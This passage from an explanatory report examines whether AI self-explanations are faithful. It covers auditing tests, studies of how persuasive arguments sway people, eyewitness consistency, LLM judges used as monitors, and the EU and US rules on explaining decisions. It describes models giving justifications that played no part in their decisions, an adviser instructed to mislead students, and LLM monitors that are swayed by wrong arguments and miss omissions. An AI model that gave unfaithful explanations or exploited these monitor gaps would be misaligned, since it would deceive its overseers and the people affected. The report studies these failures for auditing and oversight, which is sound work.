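An auditor who used only the rewording test would accept 255 of the 300 unfaithful explanations. Nearly all the improvement in the last row comes from the test that changes the claimed cause. Adding the rewording test removes only four or five more unfaithful explanations and discards about 32 faithful ones.

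The last row assumes that the two tests are independent within the faithful and unfaithful groups. For example, an unfaithful explanation that survives rewording is no more likely than other unfaithful ones to survive a change to the claimed cause. If instead all 30 unfaithful explanations that pass the second test also passed the first, their share would be 30 out of 628.5, or 4.8%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

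As before, failing the rewording test is more informative than passing it. Of the 80 explanations that fail, 45 (56%) are unfaithful, so it makes sense for an auditor to investigate those 80 first.

### How explanations sway people

A well-written argument can make a wrong answer seem more likely. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 commonsense multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote short arguments for and against both the right answer and one wrong answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each of these three conditions, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The researchers averaged each set of five and compared the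 results with ratings that an earlier study had collected without any arguments.

The table shows the average ratings for the questions about social situations.

| What people read | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

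Arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings of those answers by about half a point. Arguments for right answers lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious makes people doubt it. In every condition, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly than before. This was also true for the general knowledge questions, where the difference in ratings fell from about 1.9 points to between 1.0 and 1.5.

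The study shows that arguments like GPT-4o's are persuasive, but it does not show how people react to a false explanation of a model's reasoning, because the arguments were not accounts of how a model had reached a decision.

People can partly resist bad advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could change their answer after seeing an AI system's suggestion and an explanation. Across 3,544 decisions, they switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations in words were the most misleading kind for people with no AI experience, while bar charts were the most misleading for people with some.

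Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned from experience which systems to distrust only when someone told them the right answers. Psychology students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students adopted its answer.

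| Experiment | Did students learn the right answers? | Adopted the answer of an adviser that had always been right | Adopted the answer of an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two experiments also included an adviser that was right half the time. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third experiment, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The third experiment also included students who saw only a one-line hint, so each percentage there comes from roughly 40 to 60 people. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.

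In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser as less accurate than the always-right one but followed it just as often. The adviser's answers were consistently wrong, which is different from an explanation staying the same when questions are reworded, and few real systems are instructed to mislead. Still, an auditor who only rewords questions is in a similar position to the students who never learned the right answers, because each check produces more text from the same source. Changing the claimed cause lets the auditor compare that text with how the model behaves.

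### Consistency as a sign of truth

None of these experiments tested whether people believe an explanation more because it stays the same. Research on witnesses comes closer. According to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people judge one another's memories, even minor inconsistencies usually make a witness in a mock trial less believable.

Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, compared such beliefs with what witnesses remember. They showed 84 police students a two-minute film of a wallet being stolen and had them describe it the same day and again a week later. Eighty-one experienced detectives also watched the film and estimated how accurate the students' statements would be.

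| Type of detail | Actual accuracy | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In both statements | 92% | 55% |
| Only in the first | 86% | 38% |
| Only in the second | 86% | 29% |
| In the second, contradicting the first | 40% | 25% |

The detectives were right that repeated details were the most accurate, but they expected an accuracy gap of 26 percentage points between repeated and newly added details, when it was only 6. Many suspected that new details came from outside influences such as the media or other witnesses.

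Contradictions were a better warning sign, as students who contradicted themselves more often were also less accurate in the rest of their second statement (a correlation of −0.32). *That's not what you said the first time* reports a similar pattern from experiments in which people repeatedly recalled sets of items. The review of memory judgements describes a more sceptical current view, in which an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about the accuracy of a witness's other statements.

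People have some reason to trust consistent witnesses, since what they repeat tends to be true, probably because they draw on the same memory of the event each time. But a language model can keep repeating a justification that played no part in its decision. People who judge models as they would witnesses may therefore trust a model's consistency too much.

### Models as overseers

Developers also use language models to check the reasoning of other models. Palta and colleagues gave their questions and arguments to 17 models and collected 13,600 ratings. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, but ratings from other companies' models shifted about as much as those from OpenAI's. Bias towards their own developer's writing can't explain these similar shifts. The result also suggests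 that a second monitor from another company may not catch what the first one missed.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether such judges notice damaged reasoning. The researchers started with chains of reasoning they knew to be sound, then either replaced a step with one that didn't follow or deleted some steps. The judges found it much harder to locate a bad step than to detect that there was one. When steps were missing, the judges systematically overestimated how complete the reasoning was.

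This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because an unmentioned cause is also an omission. It may be harder to notice than a missing step, which a judge can sometimes infer from the steps around it. Nothing in "too little experience" suggests a postcode. Using several monitors does not remove the problem, since some explanations misled all five predictors in the simulatability tests. A monitor that can rerun the screening model with a different postcode has a much better chance of finding the cause, because it does not depend on what the explanation includes. Without such a check, a judge's errors can spread, as *C2-Faith* points out, when developers use its verdicts to rank reasoning or train other models.

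### What laws and auditors require

The main legal rules on explaining automated decisions do not mention stability under rewording. Some of them come close to requiring faithfulness.

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It applies to people who believe that a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but an explanation could be clear and still be false.

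The right may also have little practical effect for now. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk for uses such as hiring and access to essential services do not apply until 2 December 2027.

European data protection law already goes further. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different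 result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that if the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer differed from the actual one, the firm must explain how it reached the actual one.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that this ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, wants official guidelines under which explanations would let people detect errors and discrimination. A stable but false explanation would not serve that purpose.

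American lending rules are the most explicit. *Comment for 1002.9*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says that a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. This puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

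But lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so an applicant may not learn what would have changed the decision. The CFPB also allows lenders to choose the reasons by finding the factors where the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. If the total is the sum of separate scores, each shortfall is how much the total would rise if the applicant were average on that factor. This may not hold if the factors interact, as in the earlier example of credit history and credit use.

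In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidance that financial authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States have issued on the use of models. Most of it requires banks to document and validate their models but does not explicitly mention explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unfaithfulness, instability and misleading plausibility as separate limitations of explanation methods, and add that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. A bank could therefore meet many of these requirements without ever testing whether changing a claimed cause changes the model's output.

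### When imperfect explanations are useful

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a self-explanation can help people make decisions if they treat it as an argument to evaluate rather than as a record of the model's reasoning. For example, a model might give the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor can check whether the patient has the symptoms the model lists, and whether they support each diagnosis, without knowing how the model came to list them.

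Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if they apply to different questions. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis is right can use a good argument from any source. But a hospital checking whether the model diagnoses men and women differently needs to know what the model's diagnoses depend on, and it can't learn that from a good argument for each one.

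Seeing arguments on both sides is not a complete safeguard, even for the doctor. In a study by Palta and colleagues, people who saw both rated right answers about 0.7 points lower, while their ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. The approach works best when readers know enough to judge the arguments and can look up the facts independently.

It is easier to hold a company to a stable reason than to one that changes every time someone asks. If a company always cites too little experience when it rejects applicants, a rejected applicant with ten years of experience can contest the decision, and an auditor can search for accepted applicants who had less. But this helps only if somebody makes the comparison and the records include cases that could contradict the stated reason.

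Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a related case for banking. They suggest that supervisors could allow hard-to-explain models that perform better, provided the bank manages the risks. When a bank uses such a model to calculate how much capital it needs, supervisors could restrict the model to certain types of risk or set a minimum for the result. These safeguards limit the damage from a bad model without relying on its explanations.

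A bank can also compare a model's predictions with what borrowers later do, the kind of feedback that helped the students recognise a bad adviser. But it can do this only for the loans it grants. If the model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid.
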